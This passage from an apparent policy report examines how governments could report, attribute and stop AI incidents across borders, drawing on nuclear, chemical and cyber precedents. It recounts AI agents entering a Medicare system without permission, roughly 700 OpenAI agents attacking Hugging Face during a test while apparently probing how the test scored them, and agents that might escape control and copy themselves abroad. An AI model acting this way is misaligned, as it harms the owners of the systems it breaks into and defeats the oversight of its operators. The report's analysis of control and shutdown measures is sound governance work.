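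On 10 November the government announced that it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system does things its users did not intend. A new regulator could fine companies that fail to notify "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### Late detection

Nearly two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a shorter reporting deadline would have reduced only the rest. Finding such cases afterwards takes a lot of work. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

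Experts had described this weakness before the Medicare breach, at the closed London meeting held in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's summary of the meeting lists ideas that had notable support in the room but does not present them as a consensus. According to the summary, incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The summary also describes a gap that later applied to the Medicare agent. Companies often use their most capable models internally before release, when dangerous behaviour may first appear, but they do not have to document that use for outsiders.

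The meeting's proposals included compulsory monitoring of systems after release and records of internal use that regulators could inspect in confidence. They also included stronger whistleblower protection, so that confidentiality agreements could not stop staff from warning the authorities about dangers that had not yet caused harm. Monitoring might have shortened the 54 days when OpenAI knew nothing, but a protected whistleblower could have helped only during the 30 days when people inside the company knew.

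Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has since suggested that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) that companies training models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Outside evaluators would have a better chance of noticing what a company has missed, but they would still depend on automated monitoring because they could not read billions of agent runs themselves.

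Governments also have to decide which incidents must be reported. The Roundtable's summary proposed compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses, because a broad duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial cases. The Medicare breach shows a weakness in that division. It caused little damage, so reporting it would probably have been voluntary, and OpenAI's voluntary report took a month and went to a public inbox. Reports should be compulsory at least when an agent enters someone else's system without permission, however small the damage, because the owner needs to know about a weakness that attackers may still be able to exploit.

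### Several companies, one incident

OpenAI built and ran the Medicare agent itself, so it was clear which company should report. Most AI products involve more than one company. Suppose Kenya's grid operator uses a maintenance assistant from a software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The assistant sends a wrong command and cuts power to a city. The operator sees an equipment fault, the software firm suspects the underlying model, and the developer sees ordinary requests from a paying customer. Each could reasonably expect one of the others to report the incident.

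The Future Society describes the same problem. Confidentiality clauses keep each company's data from the others, so each can plausibly say the fault arose elsewhere. Participants at the meeting suggested that governments set minimum duties for each role, including incident response and monitoring after release. They also suggested public registers of AI systems in high-stakes uses, which would help investigators find where else a faulty system is running.

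The EU has covered part of this gap. Article 73 makes the provider responsible for reporting, and a separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents. The Code asks model developers to look for incidents in news reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and other companies how to report. An incident can still go unreported, because the developer's deadline never begins if nobody tells it about the incident and its own search finds nothing. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring every company that has good reason to suspect an AI failure to report it, since officials can sort through duplicate reports more easily than they can discover an unreported incident.

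Overlapping laws can also send reports to different regulators. Article 73 limits AI incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights where other EU laws already impose equivalent duties, and also for AI in medical devices. A device regulator may therefore learn that a hospital machine has injured patients, while the officials who follow AI models do not learn that the same model has failed elsewhere. The Roundtable's summary proposed adding standard AI codes to existing reporting systems, so that officials could find such cases without requiring companies to fill in another form.

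### Fear of liability

Reporting an incident invites bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators, and a company that stays silent may never be found out, as Kwon's evidence about the Medicare breach suggests. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution after the breach became public, and other developers will have noticed. Fines for not reporting are an imperfect answer, since SB 53 allows penalties of only up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with revenue in the billions.

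Participants in the Athens Roundtable found no single remedy, according to The Future Society. They thought that harsh punishment discourages disclosure, that a purely compulsory system can produce poor reports written only to satisfy the rules, and that a purely voluntary system misses serious harm. They did not settle whether a report should automatically lead to regulatory action or only add to the evidence.

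Under the EU Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies modest reassurance. The Australian committee's proposal would go further by preventing regulators from imposing penalties based on information that companies had to hand over about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish the company on other evidence. This seems a good compromise for early warnings, because the government gets the facts quickly and the company can still be held responsible for what caused the incident.

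The protection would have to be clear, however, because Australia is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible if they cannot tell whether a report will later help prosecutors.

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

A government that receives an incident report might not share it with other governments. The report may contain trade secrets, personal data or a description of a weakness that attackers could exploit, so officials have good reasons to restrict who sees it. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only if they have an agreement with those regulators that guarantees adequate protection. If a model were used to attack Kenya's power grid, Kenya would need such an agreement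 before it could receive the confidential details of a report about that model, and the EU would still not have to send them.

Companies also hesitate to warn one another because they worry that exchanging safety information with competitors could break antitrust law, which forbids coordination that limits competition. The Roundtable's summary proposed a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that companies may share incident details, near misses and fixes. It also proposed trusted intermediaries like those in cybersecurity, which collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and pass on the lessons without naming the source.

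Anonymous lessons help others fix a common weakness, but they are less useful in an emergency, when a government needs to know which model is involved and whom to call. For emergencies, the summary recommended secure channels between countries and guidance on using the OECD's common reporting framework, so that authorities could exchange reports even if their laws differed. The Commission wants its incident reporting to match that framework where possible. A shared format would make a report easier for another country to use, but the government holding it would still decide whether to send it.

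## Warning other governments and finding the cause

Governments often need to warn each other about a danger before they know what caused it. No treaty specifically requires them to do so for AI incidents. The closest model is a treaty negotiated after Chernobyl. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up their own channel. Finding the cause, which lawyers and security specialists call attribution, usually takes much longer than sending a warning. During that delay, one government could mistake another country's accident for an attack.

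### What a warning has to contain

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet leaders told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The government must notify other states even if a private company runs the plant.

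The convention divides the warning into two parts. The government must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then promptly send details that would help those countries protect people, and update them as the accident develops. Article 5 lists these details, and most of them have a counterpart in an AI incident:

| What the nuclear convention requires | What an AI warning could contain |
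|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the system began to act, which networks or services it reached and what it did there |
| The facility or activity involved | The model, the company that runs it and the location of the computers |
| The assumed or established cause, and how the accident may develop | Whether misuse, malfunction or loss of control seems most likely, and whether the system is still active |
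| The character of the radioactive release | What the system can do, how many copies are running and what access they have |
| Weather and water conditions that affect the spread | Shared software or services through which the harm could reach other countries |
| Results of environmental monitoring | Signs that other governments can look for in their own networks |
| Protective measures taken or planned | What the company has shut down, and what others should do |

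Article 5 lets a government report an "assumed" cause, so it can pass on its best guess and correct it later. This would be important in an AI incident. Suppose a developer discovers that its model is sending commands to Kenya's power grid. In its first message, the host government could name the model, warn that it is still active and advise engineers to cut off remote access to the control system. Kenya could act at once, even if nobody yet knew whether a criminal had directed the model or it had malfunctioned.

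Every member of the convention must also keep a contact point available at all hours. The IAEA keeps one too and passes warnings on to other countries. OpenAI had no equivalent contact point when it reported the Medicare breach.

The convention depends on governments admitting that an accident happened, and it has no penalty for staying silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, at levels too low to endanger people there. No government reported a release. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. Other countries would find it much harder to notice an unreported break-in to a computer system by an AI agent, because the evidence would be mainly in the records of the victim and the agent's developer.

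### The UN directory

The nearest thing to a worldwide contact list for AI incidents is a UN directory for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical specialist for other governments to contact, and the UN regularly tests whether they reply. More than 100 states have joined.

If an AI agent attacked Kenya's grid from computers abroad, Kenyan officials could use the directory to find out whom to call. But the directory does not oblige the other government to warn Kenya first, or to give a useful answer. No UN office relays such warnings to every country at risk, as the IAEA does for nuclear accidents. The directory also covers only the security of digital technology. Reports of an epidemic from a pathogen built with a chatbot's help would go through the WHO, whose contacts know about disease and probably have no link to the chatbot's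 developer.

Governments could improve the directory cheaply by adding an AI specialist to each country's entry, ideally someone who can reach that country's AI developers at night. This would help small states most, because they have no private channel to the US or Chinese government.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, began to set up a line for AI incidents in September 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and said the next day that they had agreed on a formal AI dialogue with an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to discuss protocols next, so that they could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. The Chinese commerce ministry placed the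 dialogue under the two countries' existing trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge, and said the two sides had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping confirmed the plan at their summit in Washington later that week. The White House said they had agreed on "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts side by side. They are almost identical, but the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used the slightly looser phrase "AI-related incidents".

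The White House also said that both leaders would use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference does no harm while both governments treat the terms as synonyms. A formal agreement would have to define them that way, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and no such system was behind the 2026 incidents.

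On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His account was more specific than the two governments' September texts, which mentioned neither alerts nor a minimum level of seriousness. But this is one official's description, and China has not published a matching one.

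Bessent and He planned to discuss the channel again in Shenzhen, along with safety protocols and standards for testing advanced models. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted that their talks had produced few tangible results so far. The United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips just before its delegation left for Asia.

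Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

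Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two sides would negotiate them. A day earlier, Trump had told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two governments is not global regulation, but his position leaves little room to extend the channel to other countries.

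By early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the channel or announced that it was working. Relations had also become tenser. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that on 1 December China accused the United States of "smearing" its business environment, after Washington warned American companies about the risks of operating there. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

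### What the two governments have not settled

The channel has no public definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the definition would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

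A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a workable answer. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of nuclear war. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, a government could send a warning before it understood what had happened. A similar rule for AI could require a government to warn another whenever an AI system run by its own agencies or its country's companies may have entered important systems in the other country without permission. The rule should apply even if the damage is small, because the danger lies in how the other government might interpret the intrusion.

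It is also unclear who would answer an alert. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents, but they run economic policy and would need technical staff on call to judge the alert. Putting the dialogue under the trade consultations has given it regular meetings and political attention, but also exposes the channel to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses, either side could be tempted to suspend the AI talks.

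The channel's most serious gap concerns companies, since the US government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. California does not have to send Washington the incident reports it receives, and a delay as long as OpenAI's after the Medicare breach would make even the best line to Beijing useless. The US needs a federal office that developers must call as soon as one of their systems may have entered a foreign network. Officials there could decide within hours whether to alert the other country. China would need an equivalent office that is allowed to speak to Americans before the matter has gone through every level of the bureaucracy.

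Even a quick warning may not convince the government that receives it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to assure Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet forces could then watch what the aircraft did, but Chinese officials would have no comparable way to watch an American company's AI agents. An AI warning would therefore need to include evidence that they could check themselves, such as when the agents acted and which accounts they used.

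### When nobody answers

A crisis line can fail because one side refuses to use it. On 5 August 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan, China cancelled talks between its military commanders and their American counterparts, along with US-China meetings on defence policy and safety at sea. Six months later, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. High-level military contacts resumed only after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2023.

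The telephone equipment worked, but Chinese leaders had withdrawn contact to show their anger. American officials, by contrast, wanted contact most when relations were at their worst. Chinese officials have also argued that crisis lines reassure American forces and encourage them to take more risks near China. In September 2026 the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum would not by itself prevent either side from cutting off contact.

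AI incidents may be easier to discuss than military patrols. A warning that an agent has escaped from its operators protects both countries without requiring either to give up a territorial claim. But the two governments should not rely on a call between ministers. Technical teams could exchange test messages every week and acknowledge real alerts automatically, so that a warning would arrive even if politicians had stopped talking. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) refers in its title to the "habit of talking" that Washington and Beijing need, and this routine would help to create one. Either leader could still order the teams to stop, but that would be more visible and deliberate than ignoring a call.

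The channel also excludes other countries. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and said the UN should have the central role. Neither the US nor China has promised to share what it learns through the channel with third countries. If an American AI agent reached both a Chinese hospital network and a Kenyan one, China might receive a call while Kenya waited for a message through the UN directory.

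### Which system acted, and who ran it

Technical attribution starts with the system that did the damage. The victim's records may show which computers the attack came from, what it did and how fast it worked. Very high speed suggests automation but seldom identifies the model. The developer can search its own records for activity at the same times, which makes it the most valuable source of evidence. If the attacker ran a model with published or stolen weights, the developer has no such records, and investigators have to look for whoever owned or rented the computers.

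Investigators must then find the person or organisation that ran the system. Account details, payments and rental contracts can help, but criminals use stolen identities and may route an attack through several countries. Attackers also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues that pointed to North Korea, but the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. An AI agent could plant such clues too. The agent might also have no current operator, for example if it escaped its owner's control and copied itself to rented computers.

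Finding the cause depends largely on the developer. Anthropic could link the GTG-1002 espionage campaign to China because the attackers used its service, although outsiders had to rely heavily on the company's word. By contrast, the coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer has not been traced.

Governments can warn others before they know the full cause of the harm. They should say how confident they are about each finding, because a statement such as "the agents ran on this company's computers, and we do not know who directed them" gives other governments something to act on without accusing anyone. In 2015, the UN experts who agreed on norms for cyberspace similarly cautioned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. Reliable answers can take months. For example,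 the WannaCry attack took place in May 2017, and the United States formally blamed North Korea in December 2017.

### When a state is responsible

A state commits a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations, so knowing who ran a system is not enough to determine whether a state is legally responsible. This rule comes from the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its draft articles on preventing harm. Courts and governments treat most of the 2001 articles as customary law.

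Article 4 makes a state responsible for its own organs, such as its army, police and ministries, and Article 7 keeps it responsible when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 8 attributes the conduct of private people and companies to a state only if they acted on its instructions, or under its direction or control. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the ICJ required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took place, and found that money, weapons and training were not enough. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal suggested a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ kept to its stricter test in 2007.

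These rules assume that someone gave an order, or at least that a human being decided to act. An AI agent that disobeys its instructions creates difficulties because it is neither an official nor, in law, a person. The result depends mostly on who was running it:

- If a military cyber unit runs the agent, the best view is that the agent is the unit's tool, so its acts are the state's acts even when it goes astray. Article 7 supports this by analogy, although its authors had disobedient officials in mind. The state could still argue that it broke no obligation, if the rule in question requires intent.
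- If a contractor runs the agent for a ministry, the answer is much less certain. The Commission's commentary says that a state which gives lawful instructions to private parties does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even when someone ignored a particular instruction.
- If a company runs the agent for its own research, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack, Article 8 does not apply unless the state directed or controlled the work. The victim's state could then complain only that the host had failed in its duty of due diligence.

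A state can also become responsible later by adopting the conduct as its own. The ICJ held Iran responsible for the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran partly because Iran's leaders endorsed the students' actions. A government that publicly approved of an AI agent's accidental intrusion and kept the stolen files would risk being held responsible in a similar way.

The contractor case is the most worrying because it gives governments an excuse. A ministry could hire a company for a harmless-sounding task, benefit when the company's agent broke into a rival's network, and then say that the agent had disobeyed. The rival could not disprove this without the company's records. Governments could largely remove this excuse by agreeing that an agent's acts count as those of whoever deployed it, unless the operator produces records showing that an outsider had taken it over. Bessent came close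 to this principle when he said that the Hugging Face incident was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. But he was talking about companies, and a rule that made governments answer for their contractors' agents would meet far more resistance.

International law lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. A state that takes them against the wrong country itself breaks international law, even if it believed the accusation.

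### The gap after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 OpenAI agents carried out during a test, shows how long such uncertainty can last.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a foreign government could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Little or nothing, unless its own services were watching |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That an intruder had succeeded, but not who it was |
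| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents had likely carried out the attack, and moved to contain them | The company's explanation, once OpenAI shared it |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two American research organisations, published reports alongside OpenAI's own | Outside evidence to compare with the company's account |

OpenAI identified the likely culprit nine days after the attack began. This was faster than in many cyberattacks, but was possible only because OpenAI found the evidence in its own systems. The outside reports came 37 days later.

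Both companies were American, and there is no public sign that a foreign government misread the incident. One might have done so if the agents had broken into a state laboratory in Shanghai. For the first nine days, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders with abilities few organisations have, and could reasonably have guessed that they were facing an American intelligence operation. If the agents had attacked a laboratory in California, American investigators would probably have suspected China because of the GTG-1002 campaign.

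OpenAI's finding would not have ended the suspicion. OpenAI has worked for the US Department of Defense since 2025, so Chinese officials could have regarded its account of disobedient agents as a cover story. METR's report would have helped, because it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them, an unlikely aim for a spying operation. But METR is also American and relied on evidence from OpenAI. A suspicious government would have wanted its own experts, or experts from a neutral country, to examine the same records.

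The US government could have reduced the danger with two messages to China. As soon as it learned of the attack, it could have said that no American agency had ordered it and that investigators were looking for the source. On 20 July, it could have sent a second message that named the company, listed the systems the agents had reached and offered to preserve the records. Chinese leaders might have doubted both messages, but they would have had a reason to wait before retaliating and something specific to check.

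### Who could investigate

States already have international investigators for chemical and biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General can examine an alleged use at the request of any member state, under a mechanism that the General Assembly requested in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988. The mechanism has no permanent inspectors, so the UN calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated.

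Syria asked the UN for an investigation in March 2013, but arguments over access kept the team out of Damascus until 18 August. Three days later, a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburb of Ghouta. The investigators were already nearby, and on 16 September the UN published their finding that the attackers had used sarin, a nerve agent. Their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

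In June 2018, OPCW members voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, after Russia had used its Security Council veto to end an earlier joint investigation with the UN. Syria refused to let the team in, so it relied on interviews, samples, satellite images and weapon fragments. In April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This showed that investigators can identify a culprit without the suspect's cooperation, but the finding came three years after the attack.

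An AI investigation could not afford either delay, since companies may delete records within weeks and a frightened government may retaliate within days. It would also depend far more on private companies, because an AI incident may leave no samples that investigators can collect from a bomb site. An equivalent body would need:

- a way to start work at the victim's request, without permission from the suspected state or the Security Council;
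- a duty on developers and cloud companies to preserve records as soon as the body asks for them;
- experts from rival countries on call, including people who can run a dangerous model safely and compare its behaviour with the records;
- at least two laboratories that examine identical sealed copies of the evidence separately, as the OPCW arranges for chemical samples;
- strict confidentiality for trade secrets and for weaknesses that attackers could exploit;
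- separate deadlines for establishing which system acted, which might take days, and whether a state was responsible, which could take months.

The AI safety institutes could supply many of the experts and laboratories. But they belong to governments, and China was not among the founding members of their international network, so an inquiry they ran alone would have trouble convincing the Chinese government. Developers would object to handing over records that reveal how their models work. The United States and China would be even less willing to let outsiders examine systems their intelligence agencies use.

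For those reasons, a body that investigates only by invitation is much more likely to come first. It could do little against a government that had ordered an attack and refused to cooperate. After an accident, though, the suspected government has good reason to invite investigators. If American agents had broken into that laboratory in Shanghai, Washington would have needed someone Beijing trusted to confirm that it had not sent them. The two governments could choose investigators now and write their role into the new channel's rules, which would be much easier than agreeing on names during a crisis.

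## Stopping the harm when the system runs in another country

A government can often stop an AI-enabled attack before it knows who is behind it, provided it has authority over the company, the computers or the network involved. If all of these are abroad, it has to ask for help. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission. No treaty specifically obliges a government to switch off an AI service when another government asks.

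### Who can stop what

Several companies and authorities may each be able to stop part of an attack. The delays below are rough estimates, based mostly on experience with ordinary cyberattacks.

| Who | What they can do | Legal power | Likely delay | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revoke accounts, or withdraw a model that it hosts | Its terms of service | Minutes to hours once staff decide | A foreign victim usually cannot compel it |
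| Cloud or data-centre operator | Suspend a customer's computers or cut their power | Its contract, or an order from the authorities where the computers are | Hours if it agrees, days if it wants an order | No general duty to obey a foreign government |
| Network operator | Block traffic to and from particular addresses | Its contracts and national telecommunications law | Minutes to hours | Attackers can switch to new addresses |
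| Police | Seize servers, copy evidence and arrest suspects | A warrant at home, or the other state's consent abroad | Hours or days at home, often months abroad | No power to act alone in another country |
| Government where the company or computers are | Order any of the above to act | Depends on national law | Hours if the law and officials are ready, otherwise days or weeks | Few laws written for shutting down AI systems |
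| Government of the country under attack | Disconnect its own systems and block traffic at home | Its own emergency law | Hours | No authority over the source |

The developer can usually act fastest, but only after it notices the problem. Anthropic spent about ten days banning the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as it worked out how far the operation reached. A week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI moved to contain the agents that had carried it out. Chatham House wants developers to build in "kill switches", which pause or shut down a system at once, and "circuit breakers", which activate automatically when a model produces certain dangerous outputs. It recommends starting now because it thinks binding global rules are decades away at best.

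Cloud operators can disconnect a computer without understanding the model on it. But they seldom know what their customers are running, and one customer's account may support many legitimate services.

Police can sometimes stop harm in many countries from a single place. In 2019, French police took over a server near Paris that controlled a malicious program called Retadup. Working with the security company Avast, they used it to disable the program on about 850,000 infected computers, most of them in Latin America. Avast contacted the police in March and the operation began in July, which was quick for a police investigation but would be far too slow to stop an attack on hospitals.

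National powers over AI companies vary widely. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but only on the EU market. Chinese law lets the authorities restrict network traffic in a region during a major security incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lawmakers in the United States sought the power to order dangerous AI tools turned off quickly (Nationnews, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

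Chatham House recommends that every government prepare emergency powers before a crisis. These powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, and would let officials demand data from companies and impose temporary restrictions. Courts and transparency rules would limit abuse, which is important because a government that can switch off an AI service in an emergency could also use that power against its critics.

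A foreign government would still have to persuade the host state to use its powers. The voluntary norms that UN experts agreed on in 2015 help a little. Under these norms, states should respond to appropriate requests to reduce malicious activity that comes from their territory and targets another state's critical infrastructure.

### A request from Kenya, hour by hour

Suppose AI agents attack hospitals in Nairobi from rented servers in the Netherlands. The Dutch government accepts that it has a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so this is a fairly favourable case for Kenya.

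| Hour | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 1 a.m. on a Saturday in January, several hospitals lose access to patient records | Staff assume it is an ordinary fault |
| 3 | Kenya's incident response team finds the same intruder in four hospitals and traces it to a Dutch hosting company. Kenyan network operators block the addresses | The agents return through new addresses |
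| 4 | Kenya calls the company and the Dutch technical contact in the UN directory. It asks them to disconnect the servers and keep a copy of their contents | It is 3 a.m. in the Netherlands, and the duty officer has to check that the caller is genuine |
| 6 | The Dutch team reaches an engineer at the company, who sees the attack traffic | The same customer's account runs a booking system for Belgian clinics |
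| 8 | The company copies the data and disconnects the attacking servers under its terms of service | Engineers needed two hours to decide which servers to spare |
| 9 | The copied records show that the agents used an American developer's model, so Kenya calls the developer | It is 11 p.m. in California |
| 10 | The developer revokes the attacker's account | The attacker may open another account or use a different model |
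| 12 | The hospitals begin to restore their records from backups | Full recovery may take days |

The company disconnects the servers four hours after Kenya's request because it chooses to cooperate. If it refused, a Dutch prosecutor could, with an investigating judge's authorisation, order it to make the data inaccessible. That would probably take another day or two, since the police would first have to open a criminal case. If nobody in the Netherlands answered until the office opened on Monday at 9 a.m., Kenya would wait until hour 58.

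A formal request for legal assistance would be much too slow. In 2014, the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that such requests normally took six to 24 months. The convention has a 24-hour network of contacts, and members can ask one another to preserve data quickly. But that network is for criminal investigations, and the convention does not oblige members to shut down a service for one another.

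Kenya could save time by writing to the largest AI developers at hour 3, before it knew which model the agents were using. Each developer could search for accounts that had targeted the hospitals' addresses. The one that found the account might then revoke it before the Dutch engineer had finished sorting the servers.

Many poorer countries could not have made the request. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, cited a World Bank report of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A low-income country might need a neighbour's team to make the request for it. If governments created rapid-response teams from the AI safety institutes, those teams could also help.

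### If the host government refuses

Kenya might consider disabling the Dutch servers remotely. This would normally risk violating Dutch sovereignty, although governments disagree about how far sovereignty restricts cyber operations that cause no physical damage. The UK, for example, has said it sees no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace.

Kenya's best legal argument would be necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Unlike countermeasures, necessity does not require Kenya to show that a state was responsible for the attack. Germany and the Netherlands have said that a state could plead necessity in exceptional cyber cases.

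The plea would fail if Kenya had other means, such as disconnecting the hospitals from the internet, even if they cost more. It would also fail if Kenya's action seriously harmed another country's essential interest, which might happen if the Belgian clinics went offline. Kenya should therefore use remote disruption, which few countries could carry out safely anyway, only as a last resort, after it has asked the Netherlands for help and documented the refusal.

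### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights. The developer can delete its own copy and forbid further use, but other copies will keep working on computers it does not control. The same applies to a stolen model.

In late February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights continued to circulate.

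Removing hosted copies can still help, because an attacker who has not downloaded the model would have to look elsewhere and might find a version that somebody has tampered with. The largest published models also need expensive computers that few criminals own. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model, although they might not recognise it if a customer changed its name or encrypted the files. An attacker with enough money could buy the hardware, and smaller models already run on ordinary computers.

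Governments would therefore have to concentrate on protecting the attacker's likely targets. For cyberattacks, this mainly means fixing the weaknesses the model can exploit. The government that discovers the danger could give software companies the technical details in confidence, and their fixes would protect users everywhere once installed. But many organisations install fixes late. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness behind the WannaCry attack two months earlier, and the attack still disrupted hospitals across England.

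Biological attacks require physical materials as well as information. Many companies that make DNA to order already check requests for dangerous sequences, though most countries do not require this by law. In an emergency, health and security officials could tell those companies which sequences to refuse and ask equipment suppliers to report suspicious orders. These measures would do little against ricin, because castor beans are easy to obtain.

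Each of these measures leaves gaps and takes far more work than revoking an account. A model's developer or home government can therefore reliably control who uses it only until its weights are published. Open models have real benefits, especially for countries that cannot safely depend on foreign services. But developers should test them more strictly than hosted models, because an open model cannot be withdrawn if the tests are wrong.

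### The US order against two Anthropic models

A state can quickly cut off a model that its developer hosts, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was only for trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

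The US government's order to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models arrived at 5.21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by midnight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

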